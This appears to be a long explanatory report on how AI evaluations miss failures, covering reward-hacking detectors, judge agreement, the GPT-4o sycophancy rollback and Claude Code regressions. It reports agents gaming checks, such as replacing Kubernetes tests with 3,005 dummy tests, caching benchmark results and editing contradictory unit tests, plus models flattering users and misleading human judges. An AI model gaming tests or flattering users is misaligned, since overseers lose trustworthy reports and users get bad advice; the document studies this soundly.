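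*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found more harmful effects. As reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly reasoned in the language that had dominated their original training data, and their performance in less common languages fell sharply. Both results can be right, because the first study restricted how models reasoned, while the second followed them through training. Neither result helps an Arabic speaker who wants to check the reasoning but can't read the Chinese it is written in.

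Software can be incoherent in a similar way. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects, including a clone of the chat service Slack. One attempt at the clone passed the tests of its server and communication protocols, but a judge that used the program through a browser found that users could not get past the registration window.

The task has 143 checks apart from the browser stage. If the browser stage had counted as one more check, the average would have been 143/144, or 99.3%, for a program nobody could use. Desai and colleagues instead take the lower of the two stages' scores. The judge could find the fault because it followed a user's path through the whole program.

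### Legitimacy depends on what the task-setter intended

People who set tasks rarely write down everything they would object to. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task in which an agent had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps that puts any list of a given length in order. The best published network used 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that network, its transcript contained no search of its own, and the grader gave it full marks. Whether this was legitimate depends on the instructions, as some invented versions show:

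| Instruction | Verdict on submitting the published network |
|---|---|
| "Get me the shortest network you can for our product." | Legitimate; inventing a new one would waste time |
| "Use any source, but name it." | Legitimate only if the agent names the source |
| "Discover a short network." | Unclear; "discover" suggests a search, but nothing forbids looking one up |
| "Work one out without using published networks." | Illegitimate |

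The same network could be submitted in every row, so a grader that checks only the network can't give the right verdict in all four. It also needs the instructions, but in the third row even those aren't enough to determine the right verdict.

Shao and colleagues focus mostly on what the score is evidence of, rather than on blame. If the third instruction came from a benchmark of algorithm discovery, the agent may not have broken any rule, but its full marks would be no evidence that it can discover algorithms. The score of an agent that opens a hidden answer file without using it still reflects the agent's own work, even if opening the file broke a rule.

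Code that follows good practice can still make a score meaningless. In one test case, a speed benchmark used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measurement. An agent stored its results during the warm-up, so the timed phase measured only how long it took to look them up, about 0.009 milliseconds. Programmers often store results like this, and a reviewer who didn't know how the benchmark worked would probably have approved the code.

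### Automating the verdict

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a tool that applies this reasoning to transcripts. It reconstructs the intended task, the permitted resources and the scoring rule, then picks out events that might matter. For each event, an LLM judge decides whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The tool then checks the judge's citations against the transcript, the submission and the grader's record.

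Across 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, HackDetect found problems in 431, or 18%. That average means little because 331 of the 431 came from Frontier Science, a benchmark on which agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. The rate was 67% among the passing Frontier Science attempts examined and about 5% among all other transcripts. For five of the benchmarks, the transcripts had been selected in advance as suspicious, so the rates for those benchmarks don't estimate how common exploits are.

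The researchers compared HackDetect's verdicts with human labels for 53 Frontier Science transcripts. The tool found 29 of the 38 cases of copying (76%), wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations, and flagged none of the three answers from memory. This means 94% of its flags were right, but that figure is high partly because copying was so common in this sample. If the same error rates held for 1,000 transcripts of which only 50 involved copying, the tool would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag about 158, so four in five flags would be wrong.

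The error rates don't carry over to every benchmark, though. HackDetect flagged none of the 820 transcripts from five other benchmarks, which would be practically impossible if it wrongly flagged one honest transcript in six everywhere. A judge that passes a check on one benchmark therefore still needs to be checked on others.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on tasks with planted shortcuts. The agents had to predict a value from a table of data and could check their score on a public test set. A hidden test set, without the shortcut, showed whether any gain was real. In one task, the same entities, such as users, appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a user's past average instead of learning a general rule. Using past averages is sensible if the finished model will serve the same users, and the basic instructions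 asked only for the lowest error. But when the instructions explicitly ruled out this kind of shortcut, the exploit rate across all tasks fell only from 60% to 54%, so ambiguous instructions explain little of the exploitation.

The stricter instructions had more effect on what the agents wrote. Among matched rollouts that contained an exploit under both sets of instructions, the share in which the agent openly questioned its method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. The agents still submitted the exploits, so a candid write-up doesn't prove that a result is legitimate.

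Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, examined 1,258 rollouts, with access to the code, the agent's actions and the scores on both test sets. They gave the same verdict on 93.6%. Since some agreement would occur by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Kappa was 0.87 overall but only 0.52 on a task in which the labels were coin flips and there was nothing to learn. The judges agreed on 86.4% of those rollouts, which sounds high. But one judge flagged 11.7% of them and the other 21.0%, and two judges who flagged rollouts at random at those rates would still agree on

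0.117 × 0.210 + 0.883 × 0.790 ≈ 72%

Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges' different thresholds for what counts as noise.

The verdicts on this task also depended on how the judges' prompt defined reward hacking. The agents' instructions prohibited any use of the test labels except through the official scoring program. Agents often used the labels anyway to compare candidate models, but the judges' prompt didn't count this as reward hacking unless the final submission reflected it. It did count submissions that had overfitted the public test set through ordinary tuning. Counting how often agents broke the rules would therefore have given a different rate from the same transcripts.

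Someone reading only the submitted code would have missed many exploits. Both judges flagged 681 rollouts, and in 409 of these at least one judge classified the exploit as directly visible in the code. In the other 272 (40%), the evidence was elsewhere in the record, including all 41 coin-flip rollouts that both judges flagged. The steps the judges cited covered a median of 31% of the transcript, so the evidence was often spread over many steps. These figures describe where the judges found evidence, and a human reader might have noticed more or less.

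Desai and colleagues had an LLM judge give each of 1,300 rollouts on their software projects a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means honest work, 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, such as probing the tests, and 0.85 or more means the submission contains a deliberate bypass. A score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of cheating. The judge gave 13.8% of rollouts at least 0.3 and 10.2% at least 0.85.

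Some of these cases were clear-cut. One task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many computers, with at least 3,000 tests passing. An agent concluded that doing the work honestly was infeasible, and wrote a script to empty the real test files and add 3,005 dummy tests. In a similar attempt, the agent described its plan in its reasoning as "a bit of a loophole".

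None of the 132 submissions that the judge flagged as containing a bypass earned a reward. But an exploit that got past both the tests and the judge would look like an honest success, so the result doesn't prove that no exploit succeeded. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how many exploits the judge missed, and they treat their rates as lower bounds.

### What a judge's verdict is worth

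These studies show that judges can measure some of these qualities well when the task has a clear rule and they can see the whole record. On the two BaitBench tasks with a shortcut planted in the data, the judges agreed on about 97% of rollouts, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.94. HackDetect matched all 21 human labels on another benchmark, including cases in which an agent had read a hidden file but not used it. The studies offer no comparable check for tone.

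Judges might also favour models from their own company. Prasad and colleagues tested this by comparing how lenient each judge was towards its own family and towards unrelated agents. The estimated effects were −0.8 percentage points for the Claude judge and +2.5 for the GPT judge, and both 95% intervals included zero. A third judge, GLM-5.2, whose family had no agents in the study, agreed with the other two on 93.5% and 96.4% of rollouts. Favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for the verdicts on exploits, but a judge could still prefer its own family's writing style.

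All three judges could also be wrong together, and shared errors can make judges look more reliable by raising their rate of agreement. Suppose two judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases, and only 1.2% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. Suppose instead that 8% of cases mislead both judges, perhaps because the prompt contains a bad definition, and that each judge also errs independently on 2% of the rest. Each is still wrong about 10% of the time, but they agree on 96% of cases, and 8.3% of their agreed verdicts are wrong.

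Human labels can reveal such errors. People labelled 31 BaitBench rollouts, and in 23 of them the label was clear and the two judges agreed. The judges' verdict matched the human label in 18 of the 23, or 78%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 90%. Prasad and colleagues deliberately concentrated on difficult cases, so this figure doesn't estimate the judges' overall accuracy. The researchers also found much larger gaps between public and hidden scores in the rollouts the judges flagged. But the judges had seen both scores, so the gaps don't independently confirm their verdicts.

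A better way to check a rubric is to have people label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the failure is rare, they should also label extra flagged outputs. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 10,000 replies as condescending. People read all 50 and confirm 40, then read 500 random unflagged replies and find 2 condescending ones. At that rate, the 9,950 unflagged replies contain about 40 missed cases. The judge finds only about half of the condescending replies, even though its verdicts match people's on about 99.5% of all replies. Because the sample contained only two missed cases, the share it finds could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

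Reading the disagreements may show how to improve the rubric. The developer then needs fresh labels to test the new version, since it will do well on the cases that prompted the changes. It also helps to have two people label some of the same replies. If they agree with each other only 85% of the time, a judge that agrees with each of them 85% of the time is doing about as well as a person. Even experts disagree. METR's maintainers rejected fixes that their own projects had already merged.

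A company can reduce such disagreement by asking a narrower question, such as whether replies to bereaved customers follow its written guidelines. People will probably agree on that more often than on whether a reply is kind, which will make it easier to check a judge against their ratings. But a high score would show only that the replies follow the guidelines. The company would still have to ask bereaved customers whether the guidelines are any good.

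## Deciding when readers and numbers disagree

A developer about to release a model sometimes has good scores but a few uneasy testers, and must decide which to believe. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It went with the scores and released the update, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery.

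Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had made many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. People preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

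OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because it is much easier to check whether a model is too flattering than whether it is slightly off.

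No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' subjective objections alone, but launched it because users had responded well. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

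The rollback restored a version from late March, called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The promise includes no threshold for how many testers must object, or how strongly. In the goblin case a year later, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex in response to what its employees had noticed. That may have been sensible for a mostly harmless fault, but it shows that OpenAI can act on a qualitative signal without blocking a launch. Commercial pressure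 also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Why approval tests favour flattery

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a business plan usually rates the answer before trying the plan. They enjoy praise right away, but the harm from bad advice comes later, and they may never connect it with the advice.

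Suppose that in 10% of conversations, people describe a plan with a serious flaw. The old version points out the flaw, and 50% of these users approve. The new version praises the plan, and 80% approve. In all other conversations, the approval rate is 70% for both versions. Overall approval then rises from

0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68%

to

0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71%

The A/B test would show a three-point gain, all of it from people the new version had misled. Counting how many users return the next day wouldn't help, since people may also return for the praise.

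The A/B test also couldn't independently check the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. If training had taught the model to earn approval by flattering people, this would have looked like success in the A/B test.

In its first statement after the rollback, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users tire of flattery or see bad advice fail. But someone who never tests a bad plan may stay satisfied with the praise for months.

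### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

Votes on single replies also affected a public ranking that month. Meta's Llama 4 announcement, which Willison reproduces, reported a score of 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena) for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the version Meta had released.

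LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's replies as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

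The customised model may have differed in more than style, so the gap between 2nd and 32nd place doesn't show exactly how much style affected the ranking. The votes may also have been sincere. Voters chose which of two replies they liked better at that moment, but readers of the leaderboard took the votes as evidence of which model was better in general.

Meta had also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release. LMArena let some developers test variants privately and publish only the best result. If 27 variants were equally strong and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in strength, so choosing among them also finds versions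 that voters really do prefer. Several of the researchers behind the paper work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

### Developers who felt faster

In the GPT-4o case, the testers' impression was right and the favourable numbers were misleading. The reverse happened in a randomised trial by METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for each one a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

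S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1

Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Among experts who hadn't taken part, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers recorded their own times, with screen recordings as a check, so the accurate figures and the mistaken impression came from the same people. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual time for tasks with AI. But to judge the effect of AI, they had to compare each task with a version they never did.

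The recordings suggest why AI might have felt faster. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which may be true even though they misjudged the time.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from experts on large, familiar projects, and the AI tools have since changed. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones:

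| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some participants also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

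Other estimates are higher but less direct. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, who typically believed AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but in the 2025 trial, tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines per hour of predicted work even though they took longer.

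### How readers go wrong

The trial's developers had expected AI to help, and hours of contrary experience barely changed their minds. Expectations can also lower an estimate. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. METR suspects that knowing about the earlier overestimate made the staff more accurate, but acknowledges they may have overcorrected. Similarly, a tester who has heard that a new model flatters people will probably notice more flattery.

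Small samples cause another kind of error. If two versions are equally good and a tester picks a favourite in each of ten pairs of replies, there is an 11% chance that one version wins at least eight. Among 20 such testers, about two would end up with a clear favourite by chance. If only those two speak up, their colleagues may think the versions really differ.

Striking examples are easier to remember and share than ordinary ones. If a model gives ten million replies a day and one in a million is absurd, users could post ten absurd screenshots every day, and the previous version might have been just as bad. The soggy cereal cafe exchange showed that the new GPT-4o could flatter a terrible idea, but not how often it did so or whether the old version would have done the same.

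Tired readers also miss faults they would have caught earlier in the day. If someone reads the old version's outputs in the morning and the new version's in the evening, the new version may seem to have fewer faults. Mixing the two sets of outputs prevents this. Placing a few known faults early and late in the pile shows how much the reader's attention has dropped.

None of these precautions is enough if training has made the outputs more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward meant to predict people's approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each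 program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the judges made many more false passes:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
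| Questions, with a reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward was modeled on how the judges checked programs. In a pilot study, they had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model wrote more tangled programs, so the judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's wrong program passed every test that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a judge tried. On the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

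The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the result, not reinforcement learning in general.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the judges had little time, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often people accept wrong answers from current models. Later evidence suggests that larger models have the same underlying problem. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more as training went on, although they didn't test whether people believed false answers. The GPT-4o update showed that training partly on approval can also make a widely used product worse. Testers and users could recognise that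 model's flattery, but the judges in the 2024 experiment couldn't recognise the errors in the time they had. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model like the one in that experiment may be fooled too.

### Weighing a disagreement

Nobody can check whether a model "feels off" until someone turns the feeling into a claim about its outputs. For GPT-4o, the claim might have been that the new version praises seriously flawed plans, without mentioning the flaw, more often than the old version. OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged flattery. If that is right, choosing it as the problem is partly hindsight, but much less so if the testers were already discussing it on Slack. Either way, OpenAI could have asked each uneasy tester for the replies that bothered them most. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

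The next step is to compare the two versions blind. Someone could collect 200 messages in which users describe a flawed plan, have both versions reply, remove the labels and shuffle the replies. People who hadn't raised the complaint would then say whether each reply mentions the flaw, since asking which reply they prefer might just repeat the A/B test. The set should also include some sound plans, or a version that criticises everything would look best. The test needs the old version's replies as a baseline because reviewers sometimes reject good work, as METR's maintainers did when they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

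A comparison with the previous version can't reveal a fault that both versions share. GG was also too flattering, so testing HH against GG alone would have understated the problem. OpenAI may not have known this before the launch, but it could have also tested HH against an older version as a precaution.

Counting then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Suppose that for 40 of the 200 messages only the new version fails to mention the flaw, and for 15 only the old version does. If the two versions were equally likely to omit it, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand tries. If the versions differed on only five messages, a 4-to-1 split would be weak evidence, because one at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. At one minute per reply, one person could read all 400 replies in about seven hours, so this check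 would have been feasible in April 2025.

It also matters whether any existing metric could have shown the problem. In METR's trial, the developers believed that they finished sooner, and the recorded times measured exactly that. The measurement therefore deserves more trust than the impression. In the GPT-4o case, the offline evaluations didn't track sycophancy, and the A/B test rewarded it. Suppose a manager thought there was a 30% chance that the update was sycophantic, and expected a good A/B result 90% of the time if it was and 80% of the time if it wasn't. After seeing a good result, the manager should put the chance at

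(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

The good result should have made the manager slightly more worried. The percentages are invented, but OpenAI could have reasoned this way at the time, because it knew which tests it had run and it was well known that people like flattery.

The last step is to compare the costs. Let q be the chance that the complaint is right, d the chance that a further check would confirm it, L the harm that would then be avoided, and W the cost of waiting for the check. Waiting is worthwhile if

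q × d × L > W

If a bad launch would do 20 times as much harm as a short delay, and the check would catch 80% of real problems, delaying the launch to run the check is worthwhile whenever the probability that the problem is real is above about 6%.

OpenAI could roll back the update within days, which limited L and was a fair argument for launching, but it could not undo the advice people had already received. During a delay, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would still have had a working version. We know partly from hindsight how seriously flattery could affect vulnerable people. OpenAI says that personal advice had not been a primary focus and that it later saw how much people relied on ChatGPT for it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. They also found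 nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though most can't be attributed to HH because it was available for only a few days.

Even without counting those cases, a day of blind reading would have been a minor setback compared with giving a flattering model to all of ChatGPT's users, so a manager who thought the testers were probably wrong would still have had good reason to wait.

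## Asking whether a better metric would have caught the failure

A blind comparison would have given OpenAI a figure for sycophancy once its testers became uneasy. A metric that runs on every release could have given it that figure without them. After most failures somebody proposes such a metric, but it is easy to design a test for a failure that has already happened. The fair question is what the developer could have measured beforehand. By that standard, missed failures fall into six classes:

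- Test not run: a suitable test existed, but the developer didn't use it.
- Narrow test set: the developer ran the right kind of test on too few kinds of task, or checked too few qualities.
- Wrong average: the data contained the failure, but it would have shown only by slice, by user or in the worst cases.
- Missing second score: the developer could have built a score that stays flat or falls when a model exploits the first one.
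- Unnamed failure: the measurement was easy, but only after someone had said what to measure.
- Identical results: good and bad rollouts end in the same result, so no score of the result can separate them.

One incident can belong to several classes, and a few belong to none.

### Published tests for sycophancy

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy, although such tests had been public for over a year. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic released SycophancyEval, which anyone can run on a new model. According to a summary on the website Artificial Ideas, they tested five models on four free-form tasks and found that the models often gave biased feedback, repeated users' errors and admitted to mistakes they had not made. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its correct answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites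 a related Anthropic finding from the same year that models of human preferences often favour sycophantic answers. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect trouble from a reward based on approval.

OpenAI also had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

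In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that the company hadn't run the right tests. He also asked what a test for sycophancy would have shown. The answer depends on the test. One kind challenges a model's correct answer to see whether it gives in, but the man with the soggy cereal cafe was praised without challenging anything. A test of biased feedback comes closer to his case. The four tests in the public benchmark syco-bench check whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's position, favours an idea because it is the user's, and plays along with delusions. Models' results on the four are only weakly related, so a developer who had run just one might have seen a good score for a flattering model.

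A bad score might not have stopped the launch either. The month after the rollback, VentureBeat reported on a benchmark by researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford that found sycophancy in every model tested. If every model does badly, a developer learns little from the new version's score without testing the old version on the same benchmark.

A test was at least quick to build. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025), published less than a week after the update went out, presented a flattery benchmark that Thacker had made with one friend. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy among the subjects. Later that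 year, OpenAI estimated from live traffic that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%.

A company can also have a useful test and get no benefit from it. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes how, over 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, studied the whole conversation and says OpenAI had classifiers (models that label text) that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process.

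Adler ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed and publicly released on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. According to Futurism, they labelled more than 85% of the messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Those rates are alarming, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the same classifier labelled 80% of messages about recipes and spreadsheets as unwavering agreement, it would be a poor way to detect conversations like Brooks's. Even a good classifier helps only if someone acts on its results. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, with excerpts, and by Adler's account got mostly generic or misdirected replies.

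### Anthropic's length limit and two other faults

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

The third of these, a length limit, shows how a narrow test set can miss a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's. It capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic shipped the limit with the new model on 16 April. Engineers investigating the complaints then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation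 showed a 3% drop from the length limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations the broader set contained or how large they were. With enough evaluations, one will show a 3% drop by chance, especially if it has far fewer than the 1,000 questions that Miller recommends. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models. Removing the line on this evidence was sensible, since keeping it would only have saved some words.

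Anthropic's internal tests had detected another fault before users complained about it. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind the loss, and a more precise test of intelligence would not have corrected that mistake.

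The remaining fault was a bug in a change Anthropic shipped to Claude Code on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break by clearing the old reasoning once. The bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool.

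The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff reproduced the faults.

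Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will also have more staff use the public version of Claude Code and, after a trial period, gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. The evaluations address the length limit, but having staff use the public version is better protection against the caching bug, because a benchmark with thousands more tasks would have missed it if no task included an hour's break.

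### The right data in the wrong average

Claude Code caches recent input to avoid processing it again. When the caching bug dropped the reasoning, requests missed the cache, and cache misses are easier to count than forgetfulness. Anthropic believes the misses are why some users complained that their usage limits were running out too fast.

In an invented example, resumed sessions make up 5% of requests. Their share of cache hits falls from 90% to 30%, while the share for all other requests stays at 90%. The overall share falls by

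0.05 × 60 = 3 points

to 87%, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. A table that separated resumed sessions from the rest would show the whole 60-point fall. Anthropic says it manages cache use carefully, but not whether it had figures for resumed sessions, so this is only a plausible way to have caught the bug sooner.

The chest X-ray study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is firmer evidence because slicing actually exposed the weakness, though only after a radiologist had labelled the chest drains. Most developers would think to slice by language or user, but few would think to slice by chest drain or an hour's inactivity before seeing a reason to.

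Sorting by the extreme cases takes less imagination, and would have put Sakana AI's fake speedups at the top of the list.

### Tests that only an exploit can pass

Slicing doesn't help if every part of the data rewards the same exploit. A developer then needs a second score that behaves differently for honest and dishonest work, and the usual way to get one is to hold back some tests. Take the hard-coded shipping function from version B, which contains the totals for three orders. If the developer shows the agent those three orders and hides 20 others, an honest function passes all 23 tests and the hard-coded one passes only the visible three. Over many tasks, the developer can track

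gap = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on hidden tests)

and look for a gap that grows during training.

An agent that copies the reference fix from a project's history passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores stays at zero. Hidden tests can also fail correct solutions, as some of those in SWE-bench Verified did.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest success impossible. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change the unit tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, so that the tests contradicted the task description. In the one-off version, a test that expected f(2) = 4 might now expect f(2) = 5. The conflicting version includes both the original and the changed test, so no consistent function can pass.

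The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions. In the earlier formula e/(e + s), the honest rate s is zero, so the pass rate directly measures the exploit rate e.

For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that the original human fix and an empty change both failed the altered tests. They removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting ones that let either pass. This left 349 tasks in each version, plus 103 from LiveCodeBench, which were not checked this way because LiveCodeBench lacks standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed.

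GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting ones. Some one-off passes may reflect confusion, because a model could take an altered test as better evidence of what the user wants than a vague bug report. Confusion is a less plausible explanation for passes on the conflicting tasks, because their test suites contradict themselves.

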